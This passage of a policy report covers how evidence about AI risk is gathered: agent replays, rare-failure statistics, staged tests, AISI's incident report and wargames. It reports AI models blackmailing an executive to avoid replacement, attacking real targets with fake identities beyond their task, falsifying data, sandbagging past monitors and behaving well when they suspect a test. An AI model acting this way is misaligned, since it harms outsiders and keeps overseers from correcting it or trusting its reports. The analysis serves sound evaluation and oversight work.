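An outsider with public data could therefore find out roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common, but would struggle to show that a new model is twice as bad as the last one. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, because its conversations come from ChatGPT. The developer has the best evidence about itself, including recent conversations, chains of thought and the unreleased model, but it has a strong interest in how others interpret that evidence. This is a good reason for officials to demand access before they consider anything more drastic.

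### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because an agent may open files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times during one task, and each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Testers can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. When a judge model had to pick the real ending to a task from a real and a simulated one, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers let the simulating model consult the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would give.

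OpenAI used a similar method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, once with Astra and once with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misconduct, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

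Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested. Its chain of thought showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unstated suspicion might.

### Failures too rare to see

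Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which is for misconduct that is part of a broader plan. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for large n.

If a system completes 54,218 tasks without a failure, its failure rate could therefore still be as high as about one in 18,000. Even a million runs without a failure would allow a rate of up to about 3 failures per million. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that language models in public use handle billions of requests a day. At one billion a day, 3 failures per million would mean 3,000 failures every day.

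A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million runs. Testers would need about 30 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. These figures assume that the runs resemble real use and that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, a million runs with no detected failures can rule out only rates above 6 per million, rather than 3, with 95% confidence.

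Jones and colleagues found a way to draw conclusions beyond a small test by measuring near misses. A language model's replies are partly random, so it might refuse a request 9,999 times and give a dangerous answer once. The researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer to each request in a test set, then look at how the highest probability grows as the set gets larger.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 requests does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. Testers using this method assume it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then have about 2.7 zeros, or one dangerous answer in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 would have about 1.8, or one in 60. The testers would have predicted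 a request that works once in 60 tries without seeing one that worked more often than once in 10,000.

If Q(n) is the probability for roughly the worst request in n, then −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different quantities follow one of a few standard patterns.

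Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger test sets, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. This is useful for deciding where to look harder, but a tenfold error could easily move an estimate across a threshold probability. The forecasts are based on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual requests can distort them. They also rely on the test requests coming from the same population as the real ones, which would stop being true if an attacker studied the model and changed tactics, or if ordinary users found a new use for it.

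To save computing power, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed wording of a dangerous answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe an efficient way to cover harmful answers in any wording. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered copy gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Asking the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. In their experiments, this method matched the results of repeatedly asking the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

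They also showed how misleading a single answer can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they made each request once. When they made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording could have an even larger effect. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. The worst of 25 paraphrases, none designed to trick the model, raised this to 19%.

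The technique requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Angell and colleagues tested it only on small models answering single questions. Extrapolation also can't reveal a failure that depends on a situation missing from the test set, such as a new ability to move money or control other agents.

### Staged tests

A staged test creates the missing situation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a well-known example from 2025, researchers at Anthropic had language models handle email at an invented company. The emails revealed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him, which showed that blackmail was possible. But the researchers had written the planned replacement, the affair and the lack of better options into the story, so the share of runs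 that ended in blackmail was a poor guide to what an assistant would do in a real office.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since worked on more realistic scenarios. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage its safety research. In some tasks, the model also had a possible motive, for example because the research would weaken models' tendency to preserve themselves or would change the model doing the work. Another language model played the human colleague and made up the results of the assistant's actions.

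The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of them and judged every one a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable explanation for doing a task imperfectly. Acting on the grader's percentage alone would therefore have meant acting on false alarms. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. Open refusal is very different from sabotage because the people in charge can see it and respond.

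Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. The tests also covered only one route to harm, so their result can't show that the models are safe in general.

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had a more worrying result. Testers gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and it seemed to have internet access by accident. The connection was simulated, and other language models made up all the responses. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when testers had not told it whether the internet was off limits. In some runs, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers.

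AISI then changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. The new wording reduced the rate of the same behaviour by a factor of thirty, from 12% to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs). Critics and defenders of OpenAI could each accurately quote the figure that suits them. The relevant rate for a forecast depends on how people write instructions in practice, and many users won't think to forbid attacks on strangers. The lower figure is also uncertain, since 2 failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

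In a group of runs that were especially likely to lead to trouble, Astra always considered what was in scope in its chain of thought, so it did not simply overlook the limits. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

OpenAI's test of a similar temptation gave a much more reassuring result. Researchers gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted a forbidden target, called a honeypot, in the surrounding system. At the highest effort setting and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. But Astra broke the limits of its task in about one in eight runs of AISI's scenario, so an official who saw only OpenAI's test might wrongly conclude that it respects them. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero in this test doesn't show that Astra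 would respect every limit in the real world.

The research organisation Apollo Research also found that an explanation in the prompt could affect behaviour. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

### A test that reached the real world

AISI based the Astra scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, including one during its own testing in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that testers ran 122 times with seven models. The testers had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally prevent misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious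 case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence that the behaviour caused harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

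The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8%), but this is not a general rate at which AI agents attack strangers, because the rate differed between models and the runs were not independent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. One agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

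The test conditions also contributed. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and several that they could not. But as OpenAI (2026) notes, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the intended solution seem impossible. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

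AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed their targets were fictional. A model that knowingly attacks a real person may have faulty goals, while one that mistakes a real person for part of an exercise has faulty judgement. Both are dangerous, but they need different remedies. OpenAI describes a case at Irregular, a testing company, in which a model seems to have had the second problem. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but had accidentally connected them. The invented target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

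A regulator should weigh the risk of such an accident when deciding whether to order tests like these. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run and to restrict internet access more tightly. Replacing the internet with a simulation, as in the Astra tests, removes nearly all the danger to outsiders but makes it easier for the model to detect that something is wrong.

### When the model recognises the test

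In its chain of thought, Astra often considered that AISI's scenario might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they aren't real, the 12% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. But officials can't dismiss the result for that reason, because models from other companies have attacked real targets after wrongly stating that parts of the environment were simulated.

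Evaluation awareness is a widespread problem. Williams and colleagues showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 records of conventional tests and real conversations, and asked them to tell the two apart. The copies labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, looked much more like real use.

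A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working. In tests designed to reveal misconduct, only 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's runs, depending on the group of tests, included a statement in the chain of thought that it was in an evaluation. These percentages probably understate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without writing this down, while direct questioning probably overstates it.

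Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. It takes the other 100 to be real and misbehaves in 5. The testers would report a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, but the rate when the model believes the situation is real would be 5%. A model that recognises a test may also act carelessly because it assumes that nothing in the test is real, which would produce a false alarm. Officials therefore can't correct for test awareness simply by raising every estimate.

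Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unconvincing environment from suspicion caused by an unusual task. Their simulation largely solved the first problem. On everyday coding tasks, even the best model could distinguish it from real use only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained much easier to recognise, because real users seldom ask for anything so sensitive. This may be partly unavoidable, but if a model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

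Researchers can make invented scenarios more convincing, though the scenarios still need much improvement. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model that runs the test drafts several versions of each step. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use. To measure realism, the researchers ask a copy of the model under test to compare a test record with a real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would rate the test as more realistic half the time.

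| Model under test | Test rated more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The more realistic tests also found different misconduct. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after discovering blatant wrongdoing with nobody to consult. The realistic versions rarely created that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused the blunter harmful requests in the original tests, but it became more likely to comply when harmful requests were part of routine work. A crude test's lack of subtlety may therefore cause both false alarms and missed alarms.

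Making the scenarios more realistic also moved them further from what the researchers had meant to test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing power on longer tests with more attempts, they found more worrying behaviour, although the tests were less convincing. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can be provoked into misconduct should probably choose the longer tests, but realism matters more if the concern is that the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

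Many of these methods also rely on a model's chain of thought to show what it is doing and why, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and has not shown that Astra does so of its own accord. Still, a clean record deserves less trust when the model has this ability.

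### What "it did this in a test" justifies

If a model tries to plant malicious code in even one confirmed run of a staged test, officials can conclude that its training doesn't reliably prevent such attempts. That run would also refute a developer's claim that the model never does such things, and would justify demanding records or further tests.

One run isn't enough to estimate how often the model will attack in real use, and even 500 runs only give a rate for one scenario with one set of instructions. Suppose customers give a model 10,000 tasks a year that resemble AISI's scenario, and one attack in 100 succeeds. If the test's 12% attack rate carried over to real use, there would be 1,200 attacks a year and 12 successes. At 0.4%, there would be 40 attacks a year and one success every two and a half years. The test provides only the two attack rates, so officials would need other sources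 for the number of tasks, the share of attacks that succeed, and the damage a successful attack does.

Officials can choose a measure partly by looking at how a result changes with the test conditions. Explicit limits made such a large difference to Astra that an obvious first step would be to require them in every agent's standing instructions and repeat the test. The case for suspending a model would be stronger if the model kept attacking outsiders under many different instructions, in tests by different laboratories with different graders. Officials should also check which safeguards were active. AISI's July tests ran without the usual misuse filters, so they are more relevant to the danger from a model inside a laboratory, or from a stolen copy, than to the public product.

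Officials would also need the test's false-alarm rate to update the probability of harm. They could start to estimate it by testing models with a long record of public use. If many of those models also fail, the test may be too sensitive, ordinary safeguards may be preventing harm, or harm may have occurred without anyone noticing. Officials would need to find out which before treating another model's failure as a reason to shut it down.

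## Role-playing the crisis with people and with language models

In a tabletop exercise, people act out how those involved in a crisis might react to the result of a test of an AI system. Officials could not learn this from the test itself, even if it were perfect. A cabinet may spend days arguing about whether there is a crisis, the developer may refuse to cooperate, and a rival state may see an opportunity. Each run takes up the time of a dozen or so busy people, so some researchers now give the roles to language models.

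### How a tabletop exercise works

The organisers write a scenario that usually gets worse, and give each player a role with its own interests and powers. Each turn, the players receive news, argue about it and choose their moves, and facilitators decide what the moves achieve. In a debrief, the players discuss what they misjudged and what they lacked.

The rulings are hard to get right. Suppose the players order a developer to shut down a model that has begun attacking networks. A facilitator must decide whether the company obeys, whether the attacks stop, and whether copies of the model survive abroad. Each ruling is in effect a claim about the real world, and the facilitator may have only a minute to make it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to make these rulings. In simple exercises, one facilitator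 decides everything. Matrix games use tables to weigh a move against the resources supporting it. Large wargames often have a separate team of adjudicators, called a white cell, but these games can last more than a week and take a year to prepare.

RAND mostly avoids rulings in its AI exercises. The crisis follows a script over two turns, so the organisers can run it in two hours with players who have done no preparation. But the players can't prevent the events of the second turn. If they isolate every infected data centre in the first turn, they will still learn in the second that the attackers have spread around the world, and nobody finds out whether isolating the data centres would have worked.

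### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND adapted these exercises from a format called "The Day After...". It had used the format to study nuclear proliferation before it staged a crisis over attacks on information systems, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AI version, 10 to 16 players usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which brings together the heads of the main departments. An expert briefs them on the crisis. They question the expert, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staff, and recommend a response to the president. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. Notetakers record the questions that decisions depended on and the powers and plans that players wished they had.

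Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. He describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, someone takes control of vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the agencies confirm that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories.

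Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times in 2025. In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
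| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players thought these responses ruled each other out. A government that mobilises against China in the first week will struggle to get China's help in the second, when it learns that the attackers were AI agents. The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But they also feared further attacks, which pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

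Knowing who is to blame matters just as much for an intervention against a developer, because an order to shut down one company's models wouldn't stop agents that run on another company's model or on a stolen copy. The players asked for a way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also noted that most people with the necessary skills work at AI companies, so a government investigating a rogue AI agent might have to ask the company that made it for help.

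The players in every run wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively but doubted the government could do so. Nobody had a list of which systems were most vulnerable, and many systems belonged to private companies or came from abroad. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. A government that wants to use a shutdown power would have to settle these questions beforehand.

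Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One group of 11 was all officials, while another of 12 included nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues pooled the discussions, so we can't tell from their findings whether the officials chose differently from the analysts. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. But all four groups struggled with attribution and shutdowns, so these problems probably weren't due to one unusual group.

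*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise in which the US and China race to build AGI. In the first turn, players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company claims to have crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

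The players also disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. The exercise could not settle the question because it contained no evidence about how long the advantage would last, but it showed that someone should investigate this assumption before a real company makes such a claim.

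### When the developer is the government's partner

RAND's European exercises come closest to simulating the decision to restrain a developer. RAND Europe ran them with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the cabinet had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

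The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to share, including its possibly biased assessment of the risk. They also had a conflict of interest, because acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed and damaging an asset it had paid for. And since nobody had agreed in advance when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

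In the second turn, a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The cabinet could still restrain FlowGPT's developer, but criminals no longer needed FlowGPT. Officials should consider the possibility of such a release before any suspension, because it can suddenly leave the suspension preventing almost none of the loss.

The participants asked for independent technical staff, thresholds agreed in advance, and regular information from developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage. For instance, a government could require a developer to give government testers access as a condition of a contract. This would be easier before a crisis, while the developer still wants the contract and has nothing to hide.

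RAND found similar problems when the danger did not come from an AI system. In its Societal Warfare scenario, China exploits Americans' fears about AI and lost jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (Arnold, Doll and colleagues, 2026) describes seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. A government facing such a campaign could serve the foreign state's aims by restraining a developer, or it could dismiss a justified complaint about the company as foreign propaganda.

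### When the rules decide the ending

In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, the players' moves change the story. Four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among possible projects. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, partly by comparing the teams' scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

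Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In most games, companies developed new systems faster than governments could regulate them. Companies often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it in their own research. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. When the two governments negotiated at the last minute, they usually failed to find terms that suited both, and agreements often broke down.

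These are useful warnings for a government planning an intervention. If it promises a foreign rival that it will slow its own companies down, for example, the rival will want a way to check. But the games are much weaker evidence that events will go this way. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so when governments fall behind in most games, the result partly reflects what the designers already believed.

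The facilitators also had a lot of influence. They used their own judgement to decide matters such as what happened when a state nationalised a company or how safe an advanced system was. All three had helped design the game and later drew the lessons from it, though they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases.

A dice roll usually decided how the game ended. If an advanced system is safe only on a five or a six, about two thirds of games will end badly, and playing another thousand will only reproduce the odds that the designers chose.

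The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI systems and draws their goals from a range that includes harmful and harmless ones. In one game, a competent US government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China's government was the competent and worried one, the United States behaved roughly as the organisers expect it to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

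The organisers decided before play began which government would take the danger seriously, and that decision probably affected who won more than anything else. Someone who saw only one game might have concluded that a pause is achievable or that it is hopeless, depending on which game they saw.

The comparison is still informative because the players could explain the difference. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries, so it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for stopping. China had little to offer a leading country that wasn't worried, and couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. It also had little time, since the story began about nine months before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived. A government that hopes to stop a foreign developer by treaty should therefore consider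 early what it can offer in return. But these were only two games, and one participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal, so another group might have reached a different ending from the same start.

In the second game, the companies' safety tests missed the AIs' desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which these AIs avoided. Real tests could plausibly have the same gap, although a human player made up the AIs' behaviour in this game. The AIs also gained much of their influence by persuading the people they advised. The exercise can't show whether real systems will be that persuasive, and a facilitator who doubted they would be could have ruled differently, which might have saved the humans.

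### Companies rehearse an intervention too

Developers are also preparing for a government to try to stop them. Curi reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company works through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

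The planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut down AI but would run into difficulties, because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and people can already download many capable models. The companies put much of their effort into educating members of Congress now, to influence the laws that Congress turns to after a disaster.

A company that has rehearsed a shutdown may carry one out more safely, but it will also be better prepared to oppose one. By the time a government considers an emergency order, the company may have its legal arguments ready, along with a list of the hospitals and banks that the order would harm. Officials should therefore include the developer in their own exercises, and give the role to someone who will try hard to defeat the order.

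### From a story to a probability

Games are good at revealing what a plan lacks. If four groups in a row try to use a shutdown power and find that they don't have it, the government can see that its plan is incomplete without knowing how likely the crisis is. Players can also make moves that the organisers never thought of, and they may discover that they understand the same order differently. One game is enough for discoveries like these.

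Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether a missing power would help by running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly find out who attacked. If those players still chose incompatible responses, faster attribution would be less valuable than the first four groups thought.

However, games can't show how likely a crisis is, and playing through one can even make people's estimates worse. In a study reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios of how Canada and Japan might develop. They then rated many of the imagined futures as more likely than before, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one, even though only one of those futures could happen.

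The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, although they were generally better forecasters than those who relied on one big theory. They could probably imagine more easily how each story might come true. Open-mindedness therefore does not protect against this mistake, and may make it worse.

Suppose an official thinks a suspended developer's first response will be to comply (60%), challenge the order in court (30%) or move abroad (10%). After a vivid exercise about lawsuits and secret data centres, she gives the three outcomes 60%, 45% and 30%, which add up to 135%. Scaling these down to add up to 100% gives about 44%, 33% and 22%. Her estimates are now consistent, but the one for moving abroad has more than doubled even though she has learned nothing new about the company.

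The same effect could change a decision. In the worked example, the government put the probability of harm at 2%, and a suspension was justified above 5%. If a day spent acting out the catastrophe pushed the officials' estimate to 6%, they would order a suspension because of a scenario written for the exercise. A simple precaution is to have everyone write down their estimates before the exercise and explain any change afterwards. Learning that the developer keeps copies of its model in three countries is a good reason to revise an estimate, but having spent two hours imagining the disaster is not.

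The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say that running the game made them much more worried about an AI race, particularly about a military conflict. They may have learned something about how states behave under pressure. But they may also have experienced the effect Tetlock found, since they spent almost 200 hours watching such conflicts unfold under rules they helped write.

There is better evidence that role-play can predict what people will decide. Kesten Green tested this in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), using six conflicts whose outcomes he knew. People who read about a conflict and used their own judgement predicted the decision correctly 28% of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, were right 37% of the time. Groups who acted out the conflict reached the real decision 64% of the time, although most of the role-players were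 students.

An exercise might therefore give a reasonable idea of whether a company will fight an order. But six conflicts are not many, and the players only had to predict how people would behave in ordinary disputes. In an exercise about an AI crisis, the facilitators must also guess what an unknown technology could do, and their guesses may be no better than the players'.

Green's results suggest that an exercise doesn't always need experts, but experience does change how people bargain. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues compared 102 policy and business leaders with students and members of the public. They used a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. The leaders, who averaged 21 years of experience, were more likely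 to reject low offers, and those with more experience made higher demands. An exercise with junior staff might therefore underestimate how often a minister or chief executive would reject an unequal deal.

Players may also find it hard to represent people they disagree with. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. So when one administration's officials play an exercise, the results may be a poor guide to what the next administration will do. Even accurate results can have no effect, as happened with the 1964 SIGMA war games on the Vietnam War.

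### Language models as players

Researchers could run Robot Insurgency with 20 different suspects overnight if language models were the players, while RAND needed two months for four runs with people. Researchers can also ask the models to write down their reasons before each move.

Early experiments gave reasons for caution. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues published a 14-day crisis simulation with eight nations played by language models, and several models tended to escalate conflicts. Later that year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Changing the characters of the people the models were playing, even to pacifists or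 aggressive sociopaths, made no meaningful difference.

That last result is a particular problem for anyone who wants to simulate a specific board of directors. A model that makes the same choice for a pacifist as for a sociopath probably won't capture the difference between a cautious chief executive and a reckless one. But these models are now old, and newer ones may play characters better.

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes a more elaborate experiment from 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

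In every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only descriptions of the options, without numbers to rank them. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident or a misunderstanding, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

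Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When models stepped back, they only reduced the violence. All the games involved nuclear threats, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

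The models also behaved very differently when they had a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents came to ignore its threats. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, cited that record as a reason not to expect a large nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 launched one right afterward, at the last moment.

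GPT-5.2 seemed passive in games without deadlines and ruthless in games with them, so a researcher who had tested only one kind would have missed the other behavior. This matters for anyone who uses a model to play the developer, because emergency orders to a developer nearly always have a deadline. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, though he thinks the deadline is the better explanation. The number of games is also small.

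### More runs of the wrong player

Running a simulation more times makes its estimate more precise but not more realistic. Suppose a model playing a prime minister orders a shutdown in 6,200 of 10,000 runs. The uncertainty from chance is only about one percentage point, so 62% is a precise estimate of how often this model orders a shutdown with these instructions. It is weak evidence of how often a real prime minister would. If the model is more aggressive than people are, further runs won't reduce that error.

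When a government orders a developer to suspend a model, the most likely responses include complying, negotiating and offering safeguards. Anthropic responded to the reported export controls of June 2026 by disabling the models. If a language model playing a company refused to make concessions as consistently as Payne's players did, the simulation would show the company defying every order. Officials who believed that result might skip a polite request that would have worked and force a closure instead.

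Payne offers two explanations for the lack of concessions. Training may have made it easier for the models to escalate than to give in, or the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have discouraged concessions, since every match had a winner and giving up territory brought a side closer to losing. No humans took part in the tournament, so it can't show how much of this behaviour is peculiar to language models. Human players might also concede less in a game than they would with real cities at stake.

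Payne concludes that such simulations are a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. To do this, organisers should have people and models play the same scenario, as Lamparth and colleagues did, and trust the models only on questions where their choices match those of people. Models that match people in a trade dispute may still differ from them in a crisis over AI.

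A safer use for language models is to prepare exercises for people. An organiser could run a hundred versions of a scenario with models as players and look for details that change the outcome, such as the suspect's identity or the length of the deadline. People could then play the three or four versions that seem most important. The models might also find a loophole in a draft order, which a lawyer can check regardless of how human-like the models are.

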